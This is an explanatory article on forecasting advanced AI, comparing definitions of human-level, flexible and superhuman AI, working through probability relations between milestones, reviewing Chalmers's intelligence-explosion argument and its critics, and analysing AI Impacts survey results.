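# Human-level AI, flexible AI and superhuman AI: are they separate milestones, and how likely is each?

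## What the three milestones are

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach a given level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given date. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level", according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Forecasts today cover several different milestones. Human-level AI performs human work or cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Flexible AI can learn and handle tasks unlike those its developers prepared it for. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence or artificial superintelligence (ASI), greatly exceeds the best people, or even large organisations of people, across most domains.

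Writers have used the label artificial general intelligence (AGI) for more than one of these milestones. The AI Futures Project mostly dropped the label for that reason in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts a series of narrower milestones and keeps "AGI" as a loose name for the whole set. Whether the milestones would arrive far enough apart to need separate names depends a good deal on how each forecaster defines them.

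### How well, how widely, how far

Human-level AI is defined by how well a system performs, flexible AI by how widely and adaptively it performs, and superhuman AI by how far it surpasses people. A system can have one of these properties without another. The best chess engines, for example, beat any human player but cannot play draughts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, does not count the company's own programs AlphaGo and AlphaFold as superhuman AI, because each far exceeds people in only one domain. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

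Gato, another DeepMind system, has roughly the reverse profile. Some people called it AGI because one model handles many tasks. But AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that most writers reserve the term for systems with at least human-level general competence, which Gato lacks. Handling many tasks also doesn't show that a system is flexible, because developers may have trained it on each of them. Researchers have separate tests and formal measures for whether a system can learn tasks outside its training.

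A driverless lorry that drives about as well as an ordinary trucker would be at human level in one occupation, superhuman in none, and unable to retrain as a shop assistant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a large survey run by the research group AI Impacts, gives one of the best-known definitions of advanced AI. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point at which, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. A fleet of single-job machines, each built by a different engineering team, could meet this definition if it covered every occupation, because no machine has to be able to learn a second job.

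There is still a decent argument for grouping the milestones together, because machine ability is uneven. Current systems are already far better than people at some things and worse at others. According to AISafety.info, AI will probably be vastly superhuman on some important tasks before it reaches human level on all of them. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI, which they define as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, to be superhuman on many. If "human-level" means matching people at everything, AI won't reach it until its last weakness is gone, and by then it will have long surpassed people at nearly everything else. The argument is much weaker for a looser target. A machine that matches a typical person in most professions may still have plenty of weaknesses and be far from outclassing large teams of experts.

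### A level and a rate

Superhuman AI is a level of ability, so in principle a test on a single day could show that a machine had reached it. A singularity-like regime is a period in which AI-driven progress keeps speeding up. An observer would have to measure ability at least three times to detect one, checking whether the second stretch of progress took less time than the first.

The word "singularity" comes from the mathematics of such speed-ups. If some measure of ability doubles every year, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They trace its discussion in the context of AI self-improvement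 to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. They do not expect anything physical to reach infinity. Frictions normally bend such a curve into an S shape well before that, though nobody yet knows at what point they will slow the automation of AI research. They also note that people now use "Singularity" for any very rapid take-off, including exponential ones.

Others have used "singularity" to refer to a level of intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge described superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of new technology that nobody would properly absorb.

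The habit of treating level and rate as one event goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would need to make only the first such machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

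The argument needs more support to justify "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not stay large or come faster. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, never add up to more than 20. An explosion also requires the ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. That is an empirical claim, and it doesn't follow from the definition of ultraintelligence. Forecasters who have tried to model the process do not treat an explosion as certain. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI that can fully automate AI research sometimes leads to superintelligence within months, but sometimes the explosion dies out and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

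Superhuman AI could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues set out four routes from AGI to ASI, and only one of them is AI that improves AI research. The others are scaling up models, data and computing power; new algorithms or architectures; and large collectives of AI systems that achieve together what no single one could. They say that several routes may run at once, and AI systems that do research might well contribute to all of them, but whether a system is superhuman doesn't depend on which route produced it.

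The speed-up could also begin before AI reaches human level. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design AI. A program that was good at AI design and mediocre at everything else would be enough to start the loop. AISafety.info lists "seed AI" as a term for a system with enough programming ability to set off recursive self-improvement, whether or not it counts as AGI. So people who forecast an intelligence explosion are not necessarily forecasting that human-level AI, in the broad sense, will come first.

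### The definitions in use

When Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, they found "human-level intelligence" an elusive notion that generated resistance. They also avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms would associate the questionnaire with particular camps. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine might be able to do most of the listed professions but not the few that employ the most people.

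Grace and colleagues used the same abbreviation for a much higher bar. Their HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Because the definition covers every task rather than most tasks, a single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply is enough to delay HLMI. As defined, this HLMI is very close to full automation of labour, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, but their respondents put the two milestones decades apart.

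A more recent target compares AI with a more capable group, the best human experts. In *A Breakdown of AI Capability Levels Focused on AI R&D Labor Acceleration*, Greenblatt (2024) wanted a name for the point at which human cognitive labour becomes obsolete. He proposed top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning systems that strictly dominate these experts in virtually all tasks a person can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost.

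Greenblatt first wrote that the AI must cost half as much as human workers. He then realised that once such systems exist, employers will bid wages down and computing prices up until people and AI cost about the same for the same work, so even a very good AI might never meet the condition. He revised it, but a commenter objected that human labour is not obsolete if people can still do some tasks at a fifth of the price. Another objection, about flexibility, was that an AI able to learn almost anything could still fail a test of performance on the first day. Engineers deep in the supply chain for computer chips know things about their own operation that no outsider does, and an AI might need a month beside them before it could take over the job. Greenblatt replied that he now sets aside such narrow experience when he uses the term.

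The usual starting point for superhuman AI is Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how much "greatly" is. The AI Futures Project requires the machine to be ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations, partly because one AI may run as millions of copies and they wanted to avoid arguing about whether that makes it an individual or a group. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

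They add the condition that the experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off, the humans in the comparison could build an ASI themselves and use it to solve the problem. For the same reason, Greenblatt limits his human experts to AI systems available by January 2023.

Transformative AI belongs on the list, although it is defined by its effect on the world rather than by a level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, who defined it this way in 2016.

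| Term | Author and year | Comparison group | Range of tasks | Cost or speed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, survey of 2012–13 | A typical human | Most human professions | None |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | Human workers | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | Human workers | Every occupation, with the same exception | Cheaper than human workers |
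| TED-AI | Greenblatt, 2024 | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely | At least twice as fast; within a factor of five on cost |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, 2016 | None; the yardstick is the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution | None; any AI that causes a change at least that large | None |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
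| ASI | AI Futures Project, 2025 | The best humans, exceeded by twice their lead over the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | No cost condition; about a tenth of the time or less |

Taken literally, the HLMI of Grace and colleagues is already past human level, since machines that beat human workers at every task, and for less money, are not merely their equals. It sits nearer to TED-AI than to the older HLMI whose name it shares. Specialists trip over this. In one passage Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording, about most professions and a typical human, to a result from the AI Impacts survey, where respondents had answered about every task. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report's prose, and the human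 authors checked it.)

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two people who agree on how to define a milestone can still have different moments in mind for when it is reached. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such moments. A capability first exists when one system has it, probably inside the company that developed that system. Deployment comes when firms and consumers have the capability in widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale.

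Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects on the economy. So one researcher may predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, both may be right. The fifteen-year gap would be the time needed for firms to acquire the system and reorganise around it, and for the effects to appear in the statistics. A developer might also hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons, which would delay its economic effects without changing when the capability first existed.

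The usual precedent is electricity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. Software spreads through the cloud almost immediately, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. There is no track record for the last possibility, but it matters most to anyone who thinks the milestones arrive together, because it would shorten the lag when capability is greatest.

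AI could also transform society without the best systems becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they call conservative. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. If the estimate is even roughly right, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense might come from existing abilities becoming cheaper, with no new level of ability to mark when it arrived. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate could fail if useful work keeps requiring larger and more expensive models.

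Forecasts are easy to assign to the wrong stage. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation of labour (FAOL) as a forecast of deployment, and partly explain its late date that way. But Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both FAOL and HLMI. They suspect that some respondents pictured adoption anyway, in which case some of the survey's answers are about adoption. The opposite mismatch occurs with transformative AI. Its name refers to an effect on society, but Ajeya Cotra, in an influential 2020 forecast, gave the example of a "virtual professional", a program able to do most remote jobs, and the arrival of such a program is a matter of capability.

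Sorting forecasts by definition and by stage removes only some of the apparent disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

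## How the probabilities of the three milestones are related

If superhuman AI requires human-level AI, the probability that superhuman AI has arrived by a given year can't exceed the probability that human-level AI has arrived by then, because every future with the first also has the second. Someone who accepts this requirement but gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2050 and superhuman AI a 50% chance is therefore being inconsistent, whatever the evidence about AI. Experts answering surveys have made similar mistakes.

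### When one milestone requires another

The rule holds only if nothing can reach the later milestone without also reaching the earlier one. Many definitions don't meet this condition. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive performance, whereas the HLMI of Grace and colleagues also includes physical tasks. A system that outthought everyone but couldn't control a robot well enough to mend a boiler would be a superintelligence without being HLMI. Forecasters could therefore give superintelligence a higher probability than HLMI without contradicting themselves.

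Flexible AI has no fixed place in the order either. A fleet of single-job machines would automate all human work without being flexible. Flexible AI could also come before human-level AI, if a system could learn almost anything but only to the standard of a ten-year-old. Automating all human work may in practice require flexible AI, but that is a claim about engineering and needs its own argument. Runaway progress might even start before AI reaches human level in general.

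When one milestone requires another, the probability of the later one equals the probability of the earlier one multiplied by the conditional probability of the later one given the earlier one. Two people can therefore both give superhuman AI a 40% chance by 2050 but disagree about how likely each step is. One might give human-level AI an 80% chance, and superhuman AI a 50% chance of following in time. The other might give human-level AI a 50% chance, and superhuman AI an 80% chance of following in time. If human-level AI then arrived, the second person would expect superhuman AI by 2050, while the first would still be unsure.

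People who call the milestones distinct could mean that they will arrive at different times. They could also mean that thechances of ever reaching them differ, because progress might stall for good after human-level AI arrives. Or they could mean that different evidence bears on each, which could be true even if all three arrived in the same year. For instance, tests of AI on office work help to forecast human-level AI, but they don't help much in judging whether AI research will get harder faster than AI gets better at it.

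### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030, a 30% chance in 2040 and a 20% chance in 2050. The other 30% is the chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. If human-level AI arrives, there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives with no lag, a 30% chance that it arrives 10 years later and a 20% chance that it arrives 20 years later. The other 20% is the chance that it takes over 30 years or never arrives. The lag doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

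The chance of superhuman AI by 2050 is the sum of the contributions from each possible arrival date for human-level AI. If human-level AI comes in 2030, the lag can be up to 20 years, which contributes 20% × 80% = 16%. If it comes in 2040, the lag can be up to 10 years, which contributes 30% × 60% = 18%. If it comes in 2050, there can be no lag, which contributes 20% × 30% = 6%. The total is 40%, compared with 70% for human-level AI by 2050.

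| By the year | Human-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 6% |
| 2040 | 50% | 21% |
| 2050 | 70% | 40% |
| 2060 | 70% | 52% |

The median date for a milestone is the date by which its probability reaches 50%. It is 2040 for human-level AI and 2060 for superhuman AI, 20 years later, although the median lag between the two is only 10 years. Adding that lag to 2040 gives 2050, but the probability of superhuman AI by then is only 40%. The median for superhuman AI is later than 2050 because human-level AI may arrive very late and, even if it arrives early, superhuman AI may follow much later or never.

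The gap between medians is also not the average lag. In the example, the average lag is infinite if there is any chance that superhuman AI never follows, because the wait in those cases is infinite. So a survey with medians of 2040 for one milestone and 2060 for another doesn't show that respondents expect a twenty-year wait between them.

If human-level AI arrives by 2050, the chance that superhuman AI also arrives by 2050 is 40/70, or about 57%. The chance that superhuman AI follows within 20 years of human-level AI is 80%. The first figure is lower because it includes cases where human-level AI arrives in 2040 or 2050, which leaves less than 20 years for superhuman AI to arrive by 2050.

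The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the probabilities of each arrival date and each lag stay the same, but the shortest lags go with the earliest arrivals. An arrival in 2030 then always has no lag, and one in 2040 has a lag of either zero or 10 years. Superhuman AI follows by 2050 in all of these cases, so its probability by that year rises to 50% and its median moves from 2060 to 2050, which halves the gap between the medians.

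### Forecasting the gap directly

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by giving probabilities for the lag. In *My AI Opinions*, the American blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026, he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gave separate probabilities for how long other developments would take after AGI.

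| What follows AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, if it controlled labs and factories | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |

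Different systems can meet the genius-level milestone in different fields, so a physics AI smarter than Einstein and a separate music AI smarter than Mozart would both count towards it. Alexander expects a short gap before this milestone because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many domains, and he thinks the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He allows more time for the century-in-a-year milestone, partly because invention needs tinkering. If each level of technology has to spread before anyone can gain the insights needed for the next, even a more intelligent AI can't get through a hundred levels in a year.

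Adding his median gap of four years to his median date for AGI gives 2038, which isn't necessarily his median date for genius-level AI. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI comes, 2049 is the earliest year by which his figures imply at least an even chance of genius-level AI. There is a 37.5% chance that AGI comes by 2034 and the gap is under ten years, and a further 12.5% chance that AGI comes between then and 2045 and the gap is under four years. Other combinations would also bring genius-level AI by 2049, so the median is probably somewhat earlier, but his figures don't determine it.

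The date of AGI and the length of the gap that follows are probably not independent, though. Alexander thinks that AI speeding up its own development could bring AGI forward and shorten the gap, and that shortages of computing power could delay AGI and lengthen the gap. If an earlier AGI date always came with a shorter gap, the medians would add up, and 2038 would be right.

He also estimates deployment separately from capability. He gives a 25% chance to AGI arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance to it spreading to half of knowledge work within three years, so if these are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. His median estimate of the time from AGI to genius-level AI is shorter than his median for adoption, so he expects that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

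### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Alexander's gaps are mostly judgements, but the philosopher David Chalmers tried to argue that the lag would be short, at least by historical standards. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) reconstructs I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion as a series of steps that critics could challenge one at a time. Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

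He argued that AI will arrive "before long" (within centuries), AI+ "soon after" AI (within decades), and AI++ soon after AI+. Each step is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. He defined the term this narrowly because the argument would be almost trivial if a defeater could be anything that prevents superintelligence.

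Chalmers deliberately set cautious time allowances. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. That estimate covers only the first step. If the first step had a 60% chance, and each of the two later steps had an 80% chance once the step before it had happened, the chance of reaching AI++ would be about 38%.

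For the first step, he relied mainly on brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the result would count as AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

For the second step, he argued that developers will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems to qualify, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction doesn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation doesn't clearly qualify either, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. His main reason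 for expecting AI at all, brain emulation, therefore gives the least support to the claim that more intelligent systems will soon follow. He replied that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and would help researchers find an extendible method.

The third step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, ability grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, total growth never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but thought that deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation was more likely to stop one.

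He also offered a version that doesn't assume a single quantity called intelligence. One ability, such as programming, might drive its own improvement, while other abilities would grow only to the extent that they are correlated with it. AI could then improve rapidly at programming without becoming superhuman at science or politics, so an explosion in one ability wouldn't by itself amount to superhuman AI in the broad sense.

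### Replies to Chalmers

A journal symposium on the paper drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four commentators who thought an explosion likely, another eleven or so who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven outright ones. Several objections concerned the first step. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, and Chalmers answered that he had allowed centuries. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that the evolution of human intelligence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. It may take extraordinary luck, and anyone who asks how likely it was must live where that luck occurred. Chalmers accepted that the argument from evolution should play only a secondary role.

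Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, doubted that the later steps were possible because ever smaller improvements approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of a new generation requires a minimum improvement. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether anyone can keep producing such generations. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++.

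A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by saying that a superteacher who surpassed all existing teachers at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers, should set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought that AI differs because the human brain limits what a pupil can learn. But Good's original argument has the same form as the parody, which is another sign that it needs empirical support. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his case might depend on it.

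Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but found it implausible that growth would then accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. Someone with this view could give human-level AI a high probability and the next step a very low one. Chalmers had supported proportionality by pointing out that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

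Thorstad also cited evidence that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to use far more labour and capital to maintain that pace. This is good evidence against progress accelerating without more research effort. But it also shows that steady exponential growth can continue for decades if research effort grows fast enough, and AI systems that do research might supply that effort.

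His evidence from games is weaker. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess and Go players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If we measure strength by those odds, the same gains look exponential. Chalmers had conceded that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, and the same problem affects arguments against him.

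*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to critics like Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that doubling the number of AI researchers would double the useful research, since identical copies share the same blind spots. One of the paper's authors replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory could duplicate. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would run out of people as good as her. Both points are plausible, and the argument gives no reason to think that they exactly cancel out.

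### Does human-level AI arrive already superhuman?

Even without self-improvement, the lag between human-level and superhuman AI could almost disappear, because machines are much better at some tasks than others. Luke Muehlhauser argued this in 2016, in a short study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He suggested defining HLMI as a machine that can match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He thought that by the time a machine qualified in the last of those occupations, it would probably be vastly superhuman in many or most of the others, so AI might seem to "woosh" past human level.

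Muehlhauser also noted that someone interested in jobs might prefer to ask about 70% of occupations, with a year's training and at human cost. The argument is weaker for that target, since a machine could qualify while being bad at nearly a third of occupations. The cost condition also matters. A machine that cost 10,000 times the pay of a worker earning $50 an hour would cost $500,000 an hour. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the machine's cost would take more than six and a half years to fall to the worker's pay.

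Even with a strict threshold, an AI that is far ahead of humans on most tasks may not be far ahead overall. Muehlhauser made an exception for the case where the abilities most relevant to self-improvement are the last to reach human level, though he thought a fast take-off was still possible in that case. Alexander gives a similar reason why his superhuman gap could be long. He argues that genius requires many skills, and that lacking just one could spoil the result. An AI that beats experts in a particular contest might be massively superhuman in some ways and idiotic in others, for instance by getting distracted and forgetting the problem.

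Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. A similar limit could apply to research. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take a tenth of the usual time. Alexander's century of progress in a year would need a hundredfold speed-up, so no more than 1% of the work could continue at its old pace.

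This is a problem for the overshoot argument because matching people at the last weak task doesn't remove the bottleneck. A machine that does the task only as well and as fast as a person will hold up the rest of the work about as much as the person did. It has to become far better at that task too, or find a way around it. Genewein and colleagues expect growing pressure to automate tasks that still need people, which could shorten the wait. If the last weak task is something like mending boilers, AI could be far beyond human researchers long before it matches people at everything. But if it is judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, the lag lasts until AI far surpasses people at that too.

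## Human-level AI in surveys of AI researchers

If AI counts as human-level only once it has caught up with people at the last task it is weak at, forecasters have to imagine what that task will be. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked some AI researchers when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others when machines can do the same for every occupation (FAOL). In the most recent survey, the answers were 56 years apart, although the two questions sound almost the same.

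### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Its first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues and invited around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied.

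The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Because so few people replied, the results could be skewed if people with unusual views were more likely to take part. To limit this, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received about $50. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, which describes these precautions, also reports that very few people dropped out after starting. Most of its evidence concerns answers about the risk of human extinction, though, so it is less reassuring about the predicted dates for human-level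 AI.

The known biases probably make the dates a little too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, including more of them would give earlier dates.

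A perfect sample would still consist of AI researchers rather than professional forecasters. Grace and colleagues say that researchers' predictions are one piece of evidence and not a reliable guide. AI Impacts adds that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, although the group as a whole might still do better.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigns each person only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The two groups were probably separate, since they add up to fewer than the total number of respondents. Because the questions were assigned at random, the gap between the dates can't be due to optimists choosing one question and pessimists the other.

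### Turning answers into a date

Half of the respondents answer in a "fixed-probabilities" format, giving the number of years until they think the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half answer in a "fixed-years" format, giving the probability that machines will reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Both formats produce three points on each respondent's cumulative probability curve.

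People give later forecasts when asked how likely something is by a given year (fixed years) than when asked how many years it will take to reach a given probability (fixed probabilities), though the format ought not to matter. In 2023, the forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

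To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers that set the curve's shape and how far it stretches over time. They then averaged the heights of all the curves in each year. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the group's probability is 50%, which makes 2050 the group's 50% date.

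Averaging the years directly would not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In 2023, the median estimate of the time until FAOL was 50% likely was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000.

Curves with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website, Adamczewski (2024) examined how far the fitted curves were from respondents' answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he used more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed. The errors in individual curves seem to have mostly cancelled out.

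### Two dates for nearly the same event

The following table gives the year in which each milestone reached 50% in the combined forecast.

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has almost halved since 2022, mainly because researchers now expect both sooner, not because they have started to treat the two questions as one. In 2016, they put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away, nearly three times as far. By the end of 2024, the forecasts were 18 and 74 years, so FAOL was about four times as far off as HLMI.

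The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 11 of the tasks moving later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left less room for movement, but one year out of ten is still proportionally a smaller change than 13 out of 37. Respondents apparently revised their general sense of how far off advanced AI is by more than their views on particular abilities would suggest.

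The two milestones are much closer together at low probabilities. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a ten-year gap. Both dates are slightly later than in 2016, when respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and FAOL a 10% chance within 20 (by 2036).

The gap grows at higher probabilities because opinion about FAOL is polarised. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from individual respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers were also spread out, but they didn't form two distinct clusters.

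When a group is this divided, a few changed answers can move its 50% date a long way. Suppose 48% of respondents are sure that FAOL will come by 2080, and the rest are sure that it won't come before 2200. The average probability then stays at 48% from 2080 to 2200, so the 50% date is after 2200. If 3% of the group switch to the first camp, the 50% date becomes 2080 or earlier. The real answers are less extreme, but the FAOL date could still move by decades without many people changing their minds. That may partly explain why it moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. The second change probably wasn't just chance, since Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

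### Why the order is odd

Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so HLMI seems to require FAOL, or something very close to it. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the survey results put it much later.

On a literal reading, the tasks that machines have to do for HLMI include everything that workers do. A shop manager's tasks, for example, include deciding what to do next, remembering what a supplier promised last month and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. The possible objection that a job is more than a set of tasks only works if respondents understood "task" more narrowly.

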